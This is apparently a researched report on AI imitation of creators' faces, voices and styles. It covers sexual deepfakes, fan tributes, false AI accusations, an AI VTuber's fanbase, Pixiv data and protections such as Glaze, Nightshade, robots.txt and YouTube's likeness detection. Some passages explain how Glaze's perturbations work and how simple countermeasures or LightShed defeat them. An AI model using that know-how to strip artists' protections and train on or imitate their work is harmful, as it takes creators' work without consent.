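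In the ten-country survey, however, more men (9.4%) than women (6.6%) said someone had made an altered sexual image of them. Files on public sites show whom strangers want to see, and thousands of people may download a model of the same woman. A survey, by contrast, counts each person once and includes images that circulate only among friends or partners. Some men described image-based abuse in general as a joke, including one who said "We're all army boys who were having a laugh."

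Among people who had experienced any kind of image-based sexual abuse, women were 1.69 times as likely as men to say it had damaged their mental health, and they more often felt humiliated or afraid. LGBTQ+ respondents were more likely than others to have experienced such abuse (38.5% against 20.5%), as were people under 35. Many of the people who harass creators are strangers to them, so the public files are probably a better guide than the survey to who is targeted, though the survey has more information about the effects.

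There is good evidence that voice professionals face abuse, but little evidence that they face more of it than other creators. They account for 11% or 16% of the V.O.I.C.E. incidents, a large share for a small profession, but the researchers searched only for incidents involving voices, so the search was bound to find voice actors and miss most illustrators.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that small, independent creators are hit hardest. The non-celebrities targeted on 4chan include some of them, but nobody has counted them separately from people with no audience. The 2021 survey suggests that the risk of impersonation rises with audience size. Small creators may therefore be targeted less often than famous ones but suffer more from each attack, because few of them could pay for removal on the scale that Pokimane did.

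## How do AI imitations change the way creators and audiences deal with each other?

Long before generative AI, fans drew their favourite characters, sang covers and wrote stories about meeting pop stars. With AI they can also imitate a creator's face, voice or drawing style, and many of them mean it kindly. But creators encounter these tributes alongside scams and sexual fakes, and some creators and fans have become warier of each other.

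### What fans make

On the website Character.AI, people chat with software that plays a fictional character, a historical figure or a celebrity. *Character.AI and the quest for immersion in fan fiction practices* (Heimberger, 2025) compares this with an older kind of fan fiction, in which readers put their own names into the story. A chatbot replies at once and can use details the fan has supplied. Many users want a romance with the character. But the fan loses the company of other fans, because a chatbot conversation has only one person in it.

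Heimberger used the site and read its users' discussions on Reddit. This is a good way to learn why enthusiasts like the site, but it doesn't show how many people share their reasons. *AI, gaming fandom, and reshaping the fan fiction landscape* (Tomlinson, 2026) drew on online conversations in three video-game fandoms. Chatbots gave these fans more control over a story than a game can, but many hesitated because of AI's biases and possible harms.

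When a chatbot playing a living streamer declares its love for a user, it attributes those feelings to a real person, unlike a chatbot playing a game character. Character.AI tells users, in a notice at the top of each chat, to treat everything in it as fiction. This makes deception less likely, but the streamer still hasn't agreed to be portrayed as a user's girlfriend.

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), Character.ai announced on 12 October that it had filed for bankruptcy. The site was still running at the time, but the company planned to close it if nobody made a suitable offer. Several families had sued, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the site, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

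Fans also make AI covers, in which a cloned voice sings something its owner never recorded. In 2023 the musician Grimes invited anyone to do this with her voice and offered to split the royalties equally. Someone made an AI cover with one of the voice actor Erica Lindbeck's characters without any such invitation from her.

Kim Jung Gi, a South Korean artist famous for drawing huge, detailed scenes from memory in front of an audience, died unexpectedly on 3 October 2022, aged 47. Within days, a former game developer in France who calls himself 5you made the best-known AI homage to an illustrator. He collected Kim's pictures from Google Images, trained a version of Stable Diffusion on them and shared it as a tribute. Anyone could then type a description and get a picture of a battlefield or a food market in something close to Kim's style.

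Many artists were furious. Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan's anime community* (2022) quotes the comic-book writer Dave Scheidt, who called the people copying Kim "vultures", and the cartoonist Kori Michele Handwerker, who wrote that artists "are not just a 'style.'" 5you thought artists feared they were training for a job AI would take from them. He received death threats and asked the reporter not to print his real name.

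A year later someone used AI to finish Keith Haring's "Unfinished Painting". Haring, who died of AIDS, had left most of the canvas empty to represent the way the disease interrupts lives. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* calls the person who posted the completed version a troll. Filling in the canvas would have removed the point of the picture even if the poster had meant well.

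### Willing and unwilling faces on Sora

The influencer and boxer Jake Paul let other people put him in videos on Sora, OpenAI's video app. Users soon made clips of him coming out as gay and giving make-up tutorials. Tangermann reports that Paul played along, first announcing gravely that AI was "getting out of hand" and then acting camp in a video of his own. His girlfriend, the speed skater Jutta Leerdam, did not find it funny and told him, "People believe it."

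Paul later said the videos were affecting his relationships and businesses, but he was clumsily applying foundation at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the complaint was a joke. He had agreed to appear in strangers' videos without knowing what they would show, and much of the humour depended on treating homosexuality as embarrassing.

People kept sending Zelda Williams AI videos of her late father, the comedian Robin Williams, though she had not agreed to any of it. Some of the senders evidently thought they were being kind. She asked them to stop, and to stop believing that she wanted to see the videos or would understand them.

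The streamer Pokimane's likeness also appeared in Sora videos, although, unlike Paul, she had not offered her face to anyone. The documented example came from TechCrunch reporters rather than a fan. In December 2024 they tested the first public version of Sora with a request that named her. In *OpenAI's Sora Is Generating Videos of Real People*, Al-Sibai describes the result as a woman in headphones who strongly resembled Pokimane except for an enormous, unnatural grin. Al-Sibai thinks this shows that OpenAI trained Sora on creators' videos without their consent. The likeness suggests that the training data contained pictures of her, but it can't show where OpenAI got them.

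Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice now on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that the company was considering bringing it back. Fans can still make such videos with other companies' video generators.

### When does a tribute become harmful?

Consent explains many of the differences in how people reacted. Grimes invited people to use her voice, and Kim could not be asked. Haruka Fukui, a Tokyo artist who draws queer romance manga, told Nieman Lab that she did not intend to take legal action over personal use of AI trained on her work, but would consider it if she had made her objection known and someone was making money. "If the artist rejects it, it should stop being used," she said. For an artist who has died, she wished people could at least ask the family.

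Manga and anime artists had long accepted much unlicensed copying. Publishers in Japan tolerate fan-made comics about their characters, partly because these keep the originals popular. AI fan art disturbed that arrangement. In 2022, two famous groups of VTubers, who perform through animated avatars, asked their millions of followers to stop using AI in fan art because they worried about copyright if their official accounts republished it. Performers usually thank fans by sharing their pictures, and they can't do this if the copyright risk is too high.

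Consent can't be the only test, though, because public figures shouldn't be able to veto every joke about themselves, and a parody that needs its target's permission will usually be tame. For jokes, it matters more whether viewers are deceived. People who opened the Sora app knew that everything in it was AI-generated, but someone who came across a Paul clip on another site might not have known, which was Leerdam's complaint.

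Sexual content is easier to judge. Affection does not excuse a sexual image of a real person made without their consent, and it can accompany serious abuse. The man who posted pornographic fakes of the actor Joanne Chew also sent her declarations of devotion.

The most difficult conflict is over competition, because an accurate homage can also replace the artist it honours. A fan who had spent years learning from Kim would have drawn one picture in tribute, while 5you's model could produce any number for people who might otherwise have paid an illustrator. 5you's admiration may have been sincere, but it didn't affect what other people could do with the model.

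### Creators show less

After a viewer used AI to finish the streamer AT's painting before AT did, several artists said they would stop showing unfinished work live. Other creators have withdrawn because they object to AI training in general, rather than to a particular theft.

The study of queer artists has examples of this second kind. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 15 artists in the United States for about an hour each between March and May 2024. They recruited the artists through Reddit and Twitter. The group included illustrators, game designers, fan-fiction writers and people who crochet. Only one earned their living mainly from art.

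One participant, who makes clothes, ceramics and prints, told the researchers, "I don't put my art online anymore." The artist now shares work only in person, to keep it away from AI developers and from a fast-fashion company that might steal the designs. This protects the work, but it loses nearly all of its possible audience. Another participant had seen fan-fiction writers put "do not scrape" requests above their stories, and doubted they would stop anybody.

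Participants were invited to share both positive and negative views of AI, but they were mostly critical. Their interviews explain why an artist might withdraw, but a sample of 15 people is too small to show how many do.

Some writers on Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction site, lock their stories so that only people with accounts can read them. In 2023 the site's operators suggested this to writers worried about AI training, but warned that it wouldn't stop every scraper. Locking a story also shuts out casual readers, some of whom might have become regular commenters. A few writers have instead published explicit stories in the hope of spoiling the training data.

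Locking a story does little to stop a determined imitator, who can open an account to read it. Locking works better for a writer who objects to bulk collection than for one who is being stalked.

### Fans find the fakes

The influencers Michel Janse, Arielle Lorre and Emily Schuman all learned from followers that fake advertisements were using their faces. Friends and fans told the illustrator Hollie Mengert about the AI model that carried her name. Advertising systems choose who sees an advertisement, so the person in it may never see it. A creator's thousands of followers are more likely to come across it, and they may know enough about the creator to doubt it.

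Fans now do the unpaid work of spotting AI imitations and reporting them to the creator. This lets them help someone they like, but it also means a creator depends on strangers to tell her what her face is being used to sell. The reports can also be unpleasant to receive. If 50 followers each send her the same sexual fake, she has to see it again and again.

Fans also look for AI in each other's work. One participant in the study of queer artists often saw fan art only because someone had reposted it with a list of reasons why AI must have made it. Several participants checked the hands, where early image generators often made mistakes, and one counted fingers. Another doubted that these methods worked and thought people could not always tell. The alertness that helps fans spot fake advertisements can also lead them to wrongly accuse artists of using AI.

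### Proving that a person made it

In August 2023, people accused the Japanese illustrator Rui Araizumi of selling AI-generated art in a booklet at Comiket, a huge fan convention in Tokyo. Araizumi had posted pictures in a style noticeably different from the illustrator's usual one. Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art* (2023) reports that Araizumi responded with videos of the drawing process and screenshots of the working files.

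Those files were good evidence because digital artists usually draw on separate layers, with a rough sketch on one, clean lines on another and colours on others, while an ordinary image generator produces a single flat picture. Another Japanese artist had answered a similar accusation in 2022 by posting screenshots of her layers.

Some artists now take precautions against being accused of using AI. A participant in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* had friends who recorded time-lapse videos of themselves drawing, or adopted a more distinctive style. Araizumi's experience suggests that the second precaution has a drawback, because artists who try something new look suspicious if people treat a recognisable style as a sign of honesty.

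An artist worried by the theft from AT can record the process and publish the recording only after the finished picture. But a recording may soon no longer convince people that the artist made the picture, because software released in 2024 can turn a finished picture into a plausible video of someone painting it.

Institutions have also begun to ask for proof. McLennan writes in *It's Getting Expensive to Prove You're a Human Artist* that artists "used to be presumed human," but contests now want a documented history of where an idea came from, and insurers want evidence of human authorship before they cover a production. A film company can pay someone to keep these records, while an illustrator who sells $20 prints has to do it in her own time.

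Creators whose faces and voices appear in fakes have a related problem, because they have to prove that they did not say something. They have nothing like the layered image files that digital artists can show to prove they made their work. Many post denials, but these mostly reach their own followers, while the fake may have reached people who had never heard of them.

Doubt about recordings can also help a dishonest creator, who can claim that AI made a genuine recording of their misconduct. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". How often creators use it is unknown, partly because any count would miss the lies that succeed.

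### False accusations

A detection website classified the artist Johanna Tarkela's work as machine-made, and people repeated the result as fact. "I'm genuinely pretty upset to be accused of this," she wrote in June 2024, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). Tarkela, whose skill had taken decades to learn, asked people to compare a picture with the artist's portfolio before accusing anyone.

In January 2026, Nintendo published photographs of families to advertise My Mario, a range of products for small children. In one picture a woman's thumb seemed to bend backwards, and people decided that AI had made the picture. One of the models, Brittoni O'myah Sinclair, replied that "everything is real", according to PetaPixel's *Nintendo Denies Promo Photos Were AI-Generated, Despite Some Weird Thumbs* (2026). She said that the models had gone through auditions and callbacks, and that most had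 posed with their real families.

Nintendo also said that it had used no AI in any of the promotional pictures. Creative Bloq's *The Nintendo AI controversy, explained* reports that this did not satisfy everyone. Other fans suggested that the woman was simply double-jointed. Sinclair had to tell strangers that she existed, while the argument posed little threat to Nintendo.

A hypothetical example helps explain why such mistakes are common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 illustrators on a site secretly use AI, and fans judge any illustrator's work correctly 90% of the time. They will catch 45 of the 50 but also accuse 95 of the 950 who don't use AI, so about two-thirds of the 140 people accused will be innocent. When most artists are honest, even fans who are usually right can accuse more honest artists than dishonest ones.

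People can be punished severely even when the accusation against them is true. Besides the death threats to 5you, Nieman Lab describes abuse of five anime artists who had agreed to help test Mimic, a Japanese service that let artists train an image generator on their own drawings. The five had consented to everything the service did with their work. On the day it launched, in August 2022, the company asked people to stop attacking the artists. Hours later it suspended the service because users were uploading other artists' drawings, as critics had predicted.

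### What readers say about AI, and what they do

Alfassi, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Fanfiction in the Age of AI*, surveyed fan-fiction readers and writers between May and July 2024. They shared a questionnaire through mailing lists, social media and private chat groups, and received 489 responses. They removed 332 that had apparently come from bots. They traced 221 of these to a single location, and the other 111 showed the same patterns, such as skipping every open-ended question. Of the remaining 157 respondents, 90 wrote fan fiction, and nearly all of those writers also read it.

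| What participants said | Share | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that AI generated a story would reduce their interest in it | 66% | 156 |
| They would feel deceived if they found out afterwards | 58% | 155 |
| Authors should be open about using AI | 86% | 157 |
| AI stories might flood the sites and overshadow human work | 83% | 157 |
| The possibility that a story was AI-made had not affected how they dealt with other fans | 54% | 103 |
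| It had affected their dealings with other fans for the worse | 39% | 103 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they cover what people had done, not what they imagined doing. More than half reported no change. Those who reported a change described avoiding or despising AI stories, and some blocked the authors. "I block them and hide all works by them," one wrote about people who admitted generating stories. Such blocking also discourages authors from disclosing AI use, although nearly everyone in the survey wanted them to disclose it.

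Two-thirds of participants didn't know how accurately they could recognise an AI-written story, yet 58% said they had never read one. Some of that 58% had probably read one without knowing. Participants' opinions also depended on what the AI had done. About 83% would read a story if the author had used AI only to check spelling and grammar.

The survey reached committed fans, most of them in North America, so its results are less informative about casual readers. It also asked people how they would feel, which is weaker evidence than changing a label and observing how they react.

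In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures and randomly labelled some of them as human work. In their first experiment, participants liked the supposedly human pictures more and thought them more beautiful, profound and valuable. Since AI had made all of the pictures, the difference must have come from the label. But the pictures weren't attributed to any particular artist, so the experiment didn't test whether followers trust an artist less after hearing a rumour about her.

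An informal version of the same test spread widely in May 2026. Someone on X posted a genuine Monet painting of water lilies, claimed to have generated it with AI, and asked people to explain what made it inferior to a real Monet. Many did. The 7 million in the title of Creative Bloq's *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people* (2026) is the number of views the post received, not the number of people fooled. The post also asked for faults, and no comparison group saw the painting correctly labeled as a Monet. Still, the replies show how readily people can find flaws in a painting once they believe that a machine made it, which is what happened to Araizumi and Tarkela.

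### What happened on Pixiv

Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists share illustrations, has required people to label AI-generated pictures since October 2022. Wei (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, collected 15.2 million works that 937,130 people uploaded to the site between January 2022 and early January 2024. About 2.5 million of the works carried the AI label.

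New uploads rose by more than 50%, from a weekly peak of about 130,000 in October 2022 to about 200,000 in May 2023, but the number of comments stayed the same. In 2023 AI pictures received about 20% of the views but only 12% of the comments, although people bookmarked them roughly in proportion to their number. Visitors seem to have been happy to view and save AI pictures, but they talked mainly to human artists.

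One reason may be that the people posting AI pictures talked less themselves. They left 42% of their works without a caption, compared with 29% of human-made works. They also linked more often to sites where viewers could pay them.

Wei counted 69,326 newcomers posting human-made art from January to April 2022 and 66,463 in the same months of 2023. That is a fall of 4.1% from the 2022 figure, though the paper gives it as 4.3%. Artists who had been on the site for years stayed as active as before.

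A fall that small between two periods, with no comparison group, could have other causes, such as changes in how many people took up drawing after the pandemic. The number of new creators recovered after May 2023, when Pixiv banned using AI to emulate a particular artist's style and removed AI work from its subscription service, Fanbox. This fits the idea that AI pictures had been discouraging newcomers. However, Pixiv introduced the two rules together, so Wei's data can't show which of them mattered, if either did. Some human artists also left around that time in protest at what they saw as abuse of AI.

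These measurements are now dated because image generators have improved a great deal since January 2024. They also depend on people labelling their work honestly, and Fanbox's ban on AI gave anyone earning money there a reason not to.

None of this research isolates the effect of abusive imitation. Alfassi and colleagues asked about AI stories in general, the queer artists mostly discussed training and undisclosed AI art, and Wei counted every labelled picture, whether or not it copied anyone. To measure the effect of imitation, researchers would have to follow creators who had been imitated and similar creators who had not, then compare how much each group posted and how their audiences treated them. No such study seems to exist. The evidence on the effects of abuse comes from individual cases.

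### An artificial streamer with loyal fans

In January 2023 Pokimane wondered during a stream whether software like ChatGPT might one day replace people like her. She called the idea "freaky" but thought that an AI streamer made then would probably not be very advanced. By late 2024 an AI streamer called Neuro-sama had been nominated for VTuber of the Year. She appears on screen as an animated girl, a language model generates what she says, and nobody pretends that a human is performing her.

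Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, surveyed 334 of Neuro-sama's fans and interviewed 12. Of those surveyed, 99% said they were fond of the character, 98% found its streams comforting, and 83% thought it had a coherent personality. They were first attracted by the way it interacted with the audience, which 92% called important, and by its unpredictability, which 90% called important.

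Some fans became loyal through shared drama. During a birthday stream for Evil Neuro, a second AI character, viewers felt the event treated Evil unfairly and rallied to her defence. Others enjoyed debating whether Neuro-sama's emotions were real, and many called it their "electronic daughter". Ye and colleagues conclude that these fans look for consistency and don't need the performer to be human. With a human VTuber, part of the bond depends on the person behind the avatar, who might quit or turn out to differ from the character.

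Fans also pay. Researchers compared the chat on Neuro-sama's Twitch streams with the chat of two human VTubers who have a similar style.

| | Neuro-sama | Filian | Camila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of streams | 20.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| Chat messages | 550,628 | 328,645 | 201,511 |
| Paid messages | 838 | 278 | 282 |
| Paid messages per hour | 41 | 12 | 12 |
| Paid messages per 1,000 chat messages | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

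Neuro-sama received more than three times as many paid messages an hour as either human streamer. Much of the difference came from its busier chat. Per chat message, its fans paid only slightly more often than Camila's. Ye and colleagues think many fans pay to steer the show, since a highlighted question can send the character in a new direction.

The near-unanimous affection is less surprising given that the researchers recruited through Neuro-sama fan groups and offered plush toys of the character as prizes. People who disliked the streams were unlikely to answer. The study is still good evidence that some people can form a parasocial relationship with a performer they know is artificial. About half of those surveyed had not regularly watched human VTubers before, so Neuro-sama did not simply take over an existing audience.

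Neuro-sama's fans and the fan-fiction readers may want different things, and no one has asked both groups the same questions. But their answers are compatible, because most of the fan-fiction readers said they would feel deceived if they learned afterwards that AI had written a story, and Neuro-sama's viewers know from the start that they are watching an AI. A follower who pays a clone of an OnlyFans creator believes he is talking to the woman herself, and when his angry message reaches her, she also believes he is talking to her.

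## What can creators and platforms do to prevent or remove it?

Illustrators can alter their pictures before posting so that AI models learn less from them. Streamers and singers have fewer ways to protect their faces and voices in advance, so they mostly depend on platforms to find and remove fakes.

### Altering a picture before posting it

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs from the University of Chicago that make small changes to a picture's pixels. The picture looks almost the same to people, but an image model trained on it learns something false.

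Researchers designed Glaze to stop people from imitating an artist's style by fine-tuning. An image model converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise what it looks like. Glaze makes a second version of the drawing in a very different style, such as thick oil paint. It then searches for a small change to the original that brings its features close to those of the second version. If *x* is the drawing, *y* is the repainted version, *d* is the change and *F* is the conversion into features, Glaze tries to make

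‖*F*(*x* + *d*) − *F*(*y*)‖²

as small as possible while keeping *d* below a limit on how visible the change can be. Ines's fox still appears to have soft outlines, but a LoRA file trained on 40 altered foxes should produce something closer to oil paintings.

Nightshade changes the apparent subject of a picture. It might give a picture of a dog the features of a cat, while the caption still mentions a dog. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts drawing cats when people ask for dogs. Shan and colleagues, who built both programs, reported in *Nightshade* (2024) that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the output for one prompt in a version of Stable Diffusion. They meant Nightshade to deter developers from taking pictures without permission. It does not protect the style of the artist who uses it.

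Neither program stops someone from reposting a drawing or printing it on shirts, or changes pictures that people have already downloaded. Glaze offers little protection against image-to-image generation, which starts from the visible drawing. It also takes minutes to process a picture, so it would not have helped the streamer AT, whose viewer finished a painting during a live broadcast.

In *Glaze* (2023), the program's own designers surveyed more than 1,000 artists and found that Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time, or more than 85% when the imitator tried to counter it.

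Independent tests have been much less encouraging. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested Glaze and two similar programs, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. People compared imitations from models trained on protected pictures with imitations from models trained on the unprotected originals. If the protection had no effect, they would choose each kind about half the time. With the most effective countermeasure, which took little skill, they typically chose the imitation of the protected work more than 40% of the time, so most of the protection had gone.

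Foerster and colleagues (2025) built LightShed, a system that recognised pictures treated with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the treatment. Developers could use such a system to clean the pictures and train on them anyway, which would be bad for artists. But they could also use it to leave treated pictures out of training, which is what many of Nightshade's users want.

An artist applies Glaze to a picture once, so someone who fails to imitate it today can keep the file and try again with better software. Glaze may still deter people who only want pictures that are easy to use, but it is not a good reason for artists to post work they would otherwise have kept private.

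### Opt-outs and provenance records

An artist can use a training opt-out to ask AI developers not to train on her work. The most common kind is robots.txt, a website file that lists pages automated crawlers should not collect. Some art sites instead add a tag to each picture, and some developers check a registry of artists who have objected. No general US law requires developers to obey these requests. In the European Union, they can have legal force, but only if software can read them, as the photographer Robert Kneschke found.

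Many artists don't know about these tools or can't use them. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu et al., 2025) surveyed more than 200 professional artists. About two-thirds had used Glaze, but around 60% had never heard of robots.txt. Many used website services that did not let them edit the file. Most but not all of the large AI companies' crawlers followed robots.txt.

An opt-out affects only future collection. It cannot remove a drawing from a model that has already been trained, and it may not cover copies on other people's websites. It also doesn't stop a fan from saving pictures by hand. Training the model named after Hollie Mengert took only 32 illustrations, which someone could collect that way in a few minutes.

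A provenance record shows where a file came from. Under a standard called Content Credentials, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file. The record includes a short code computed from the file's contents, which no longer matches if someone alters the file afterwards. Many AI companies attach similar records to their generators' output, and platforms can use them to label the content.

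A missing record doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake, because most genuine pictures don't have one and people can strip it from a fake. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues add in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) that these methods don't help with open models whose makers attach no record. They also cite an audit in which platforms often failed to label AI content even when it carried a standard record.

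If an illustrator is accused of using AI, a record of hours of editing could support her account. But the record shows who signed the file and when, not necessarily who drew it. Someone could copy a sketch from a livestream and sign the copy before the artist signs her finished drawing.

### Enrolling a face on YouTube

Suppose a viewer tells Ines about a YouTube video in which a copy of her face recommends a cryptocurrency casino. She can complain about that video immediately. To find others, she can enrol in YouTube's likeness detection. YouTube opened it to members of its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025 and to all adult creators in May 2026, according to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026). YouTube still called it experimental and did not offer it in every country.

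According to YouTube's help page in April 2026, Ines has to own or manage a channel. She opens YouTube Studio, the site's control panel for creators, agrees to let YouTube use biometric technology to search for her, and submits a government ID and a short video of her face. Verification can take five days. It can fail if several people share one Google account, because the name on the ID has to match the one on the payment profile.

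YouTube uses Ines's selfie video and images from her uploads to make a template, a mathematical description of her face. It compares each new upload only once with the templates of everyone who has enrolled. Rijo confirms that YouTube does not scan older videos. The casino advertisement was already up when Ines enrolled, so she has to report it herself. The system also can't find copies on TikTok or Instagram.

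Her review list may include genuine clips of her that other channels have uploaded, and YouTube won't remove these under its privacy rules. YouTube describes an empty list as a normal sign that few people are posting fakes of her, but it also acknowledges that the system can miss fakes.

### A likeness request or a copyright request?

For each match, Ines can ask YouTube to remove the video, either because it imitates her or because it copies her work, or she can archive the match and leave the video up.

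A likeness request is a privacy complaint, and under YouTube's privacy guidelines the video has to show a realistic altered or synthetic version of Ines. Reviewers consider whether viewers can identify her, whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI, and whether the video is parody or has some other public interest. They also consider whether it shows a well-known person doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product, so the casino advertisement is a strong case. A crude cartoon of her probably isn't a strong case, even if it upsets her, because it isn't realistic.

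Tubefilter (2024) reported that the uploader gets 48 hours to remove the likeness or delete the video before YouTube reviews the complaint. This deadline is separate from any set by law. If the fake is sexual, Ines can also rely on YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies*, which ban unwanted sexualisation of an identifiable person and sharing non-consensual intimate imagery.

A copyright request is appropriate only if the video uses something she owns, such as footage from her stream or her drawing of the fox. YouTube tells creators to consider fair use before sending one.

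The two routes also differ in how much they reveal about her. In a copyright case, YouTube may give the uploader her name and email address. In its 2024 privacy complaint form, *YT privacy AI complaint*, YouTube promises not to release the complainant's name or contact details without consent. That promise may be less simple now, because YouTube has since introduced likeness claims that let the uploader see who filed them.

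### Likeness claims and the four grounds of dispute

YouTube announced changes to likeness claims on 19 August 2026. They appear next to Content ID claims in the "Claims" menu, formerly called "Copyright" (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). A likeness claim can block a video completely. Unlike a copyright removal, it doesn't put a strike on the uploader's channel. The claimant also can't take the video's advertising money, which a Content ID claim allows.

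The uploader sees who filed the claim and whose likeness the system detected. These may be different people, since a manager can file for a creator. Rijo does not report whether the notice shows a legal name or a channel name. YouTube fills in likeness requests with the name from the creator's identity document, so the notice might reveal the legal name of a streamer who has kept it secret.

Uploaders can dispute a claim on four grounds:

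| Ground | What the uploader has to show | How it might apply to Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | The person gave documented, verified permission | She signed a release for a sponsor's advertisement |
| Parody, satire or public interest | The video uses the likeness for comedy, criticism or news | A sketch makes fun of her terrible jokes |
| Not altered or made with AI | The recording is authentic and unedited | A fan filmed her at a convention |
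| Claimed content doesn't appear | The person's face or voice is not in the video | The woman on screen only resembles her |

Uploaders can't use a person's likeness without permission even if they label the fake as AI-made, according to Google's help article, which Rijo quotes. A label tells viewers that Ines didn't really recommend the casino, but the fake still uses her face without her permission.

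YouTube did not say how long it takes to review a dispute, whether a person always reviews it, or how many disputes succeed. In November 2025, creators reported that YouTube had rejected their appeals within minutes, which made them doubt that anyone had looked at their cases.

It is also hard to tell how well the whole system works. In April 2026 YouTube said the number of removals so far was "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. Creators may have left most matches up because they were harmless, the system may have missed harmful fakes, or YouTube may have refused many requests. There is no way to tell which from the number of removals without also knowing the number of fakes, matches and refusals. YouTube's statement also came before it opened enrolment to all adults.

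### Finding a cloned voice

In April 2026, YouTube's likeness detection could search only for faces, though creators could report a cloned voice by hand. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, reported in September that YouTube was adding voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate. Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, said voice would come later. An extra check on a face match would not find a video that uses a creator's cloned voice over footage that doesn't show the creator.

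YouTube announced a separate tool for singers on 4 December 2026. According to *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026), it scans YouTube for AI-generated content that simulates a participating artist's singing voice. The artist can then request removal or leave the content up. YouTube has only begun to roll the tool out, so there are no results yet. Gao and colleagues had already found technology of this kind promised on YouTube's blog when they collected their data in spring 2025.

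*YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reports that artists can't yet earn money from the songs the tool finds. So a singer who likes a fan's cover can tolerate it, but can't use the arrangement Grimes offered, which was to take a share of the income.

The tool might help Murphy Campbell find AI covers on YouTube, but it would not have removed the fakes from Spotify or stopped a stranger's Content ID claims on her videos.

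### What enrolment costs

Ines has to give YouTube more information about herself so that it can find fakes of her face. YouTube keeps her selfie video, legal name and face template for up to three years after she last signs in. Each sign-in restarts that period, so if she stays active, YouTube keeps the data until she withdraws her consent or deletes her account. If she turns the feature off, YouTube deletes this data, but details from her identity document remain in her Google payment profile until she deletes them there.

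TechRadar reported that creators reacted badly to the identity requirement. YouTube has a good reason for it, since without it an impostor could enrol as Ines and might get her real videos blocked. The company does not use the data to train its generative models without consent. Creators can tick a separate, optional box to let it use their face and voice templates to improve detection.

The main danger is a leak. *The Report Button is Just for Decoration* (Zhong, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes how the messaging service Discord introduced age checks in Britain and Australia, and a breach at a customer service contractor then exposed photographs of users' identity documents. There is no sign that this has happened at YouTube. YouTube already has hundreds of hours of Ines's face, so the template adds less than it might seem, but enrolment also creates a verified link between her face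 and her legal name. For someone who has already been stalked or doxxed, that link could be more dangerous than an occasional fake advertisement.

YouTube's likeness detection is of doubtful benefit to creators who don't show their faces, because its instructions mention only human faces. If someone copies a VTuber's animated character, a copyright request will probably be more useful, provided the VTuber owns the design. An illustrator who posts only drawings could enrol, but the system would look for her face, which her imitators have never seen.

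YouTube also has to protect people who make jokes about creators. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) notes that the company allows parody and satire and doesn't guarantee removal. But a claim can block a sketch, and the comedian then has to persuade a reviewer that it was a joke. If the review takes two weeks, a topical joke is out of date by the time it returns. Because the claim doesn't carry a strike, the comedian can at least dispute it without risking the channel.

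Conversely, someone who makes a deepfake of a streamer to humiliate her can call it satire, and a reviewer who doesn't know the history between them may believe that.

### Rules on other services

Creators can't rely on other services to work the same way. Gao and colleagues reviewed the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Twenty-seven platforms explicitly described how they dealt with users' AI-generated content. Of these, 25 applied their existing rules against things like impersonation and harassment, 18 had rules or systems for labelling AI content, six limited how people could earn money from it, and five restricted what people could post.

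The table gives the rules of four services that matter to musicians, illustrators and makers of short videos.

| Service | Rules on AI content in 2025 | Limits on earning money from it |
|---|---|---|
| SoundCloud (music) | Banned impersonation with AI, and uploaders had to hold the necessary rights | Approved only AI content made with its partner companies |
| TikTok (short video) | Creators had to label realistic AI content and could not remove automatic labels | None described |
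| DeviantArt (images) | Artists had to label AI work unless the AI part was small | Sellers had to label it or might have to refund buyers |
| Pixiv (images) | Artists had to label work made mostly by AI, and viewers could hide it | Banned |

Most of these rules concern how someone made a work, not whose style it imitates. Someone on Pixiv could correctly label a hundred AI pictures in Ines's style, and the labels would give her no control over them. DeviantArt came closer to addressing imitation by requiring anyone who named an artist in a prompt for the site's own image generator to tag that artist when posting the result. This gave the artist a chance to find out, but the rule did not require the artist's permission, and people could avoid it by using another generator.

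SoundCloud's rules were more useful to an imitated singer because they banned impersonation and made uploaders responsible for having the rights. But Gao and colleagues collected written policies, not evidence of how companies enforced them, and a ban on impersonation does little to help if the fake stays up after a report. One of the nine researchers works for Google, YouTube's parent company, though the findings were not especially favorable to YouTube.

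Music services have become stricter about AI-generated music since 2025. Flynn reports that Tidal will ban fully AI-generated music from 9 December 2026. Deezer labels such music and leaves it out of recommendations. Spotify labels AI-generated artists and restricts how it recommends them. YouTube is excluding fully AI-generated tracks from the subscription money it shares among musicians, although these tracks can still earn money from advertising.

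These changes make mass-produced music less profitable, which should discourage some scammers who put fake songs on real musicians' pages. But they depend on detecting AI, and they don't settle who may use a singer's name. A recording that combines a human guitarist with a cloned voice might not count as fully AI-generated, even though it could be the most convincing kind of fake.

### What 19 YouTube creators do about harassment

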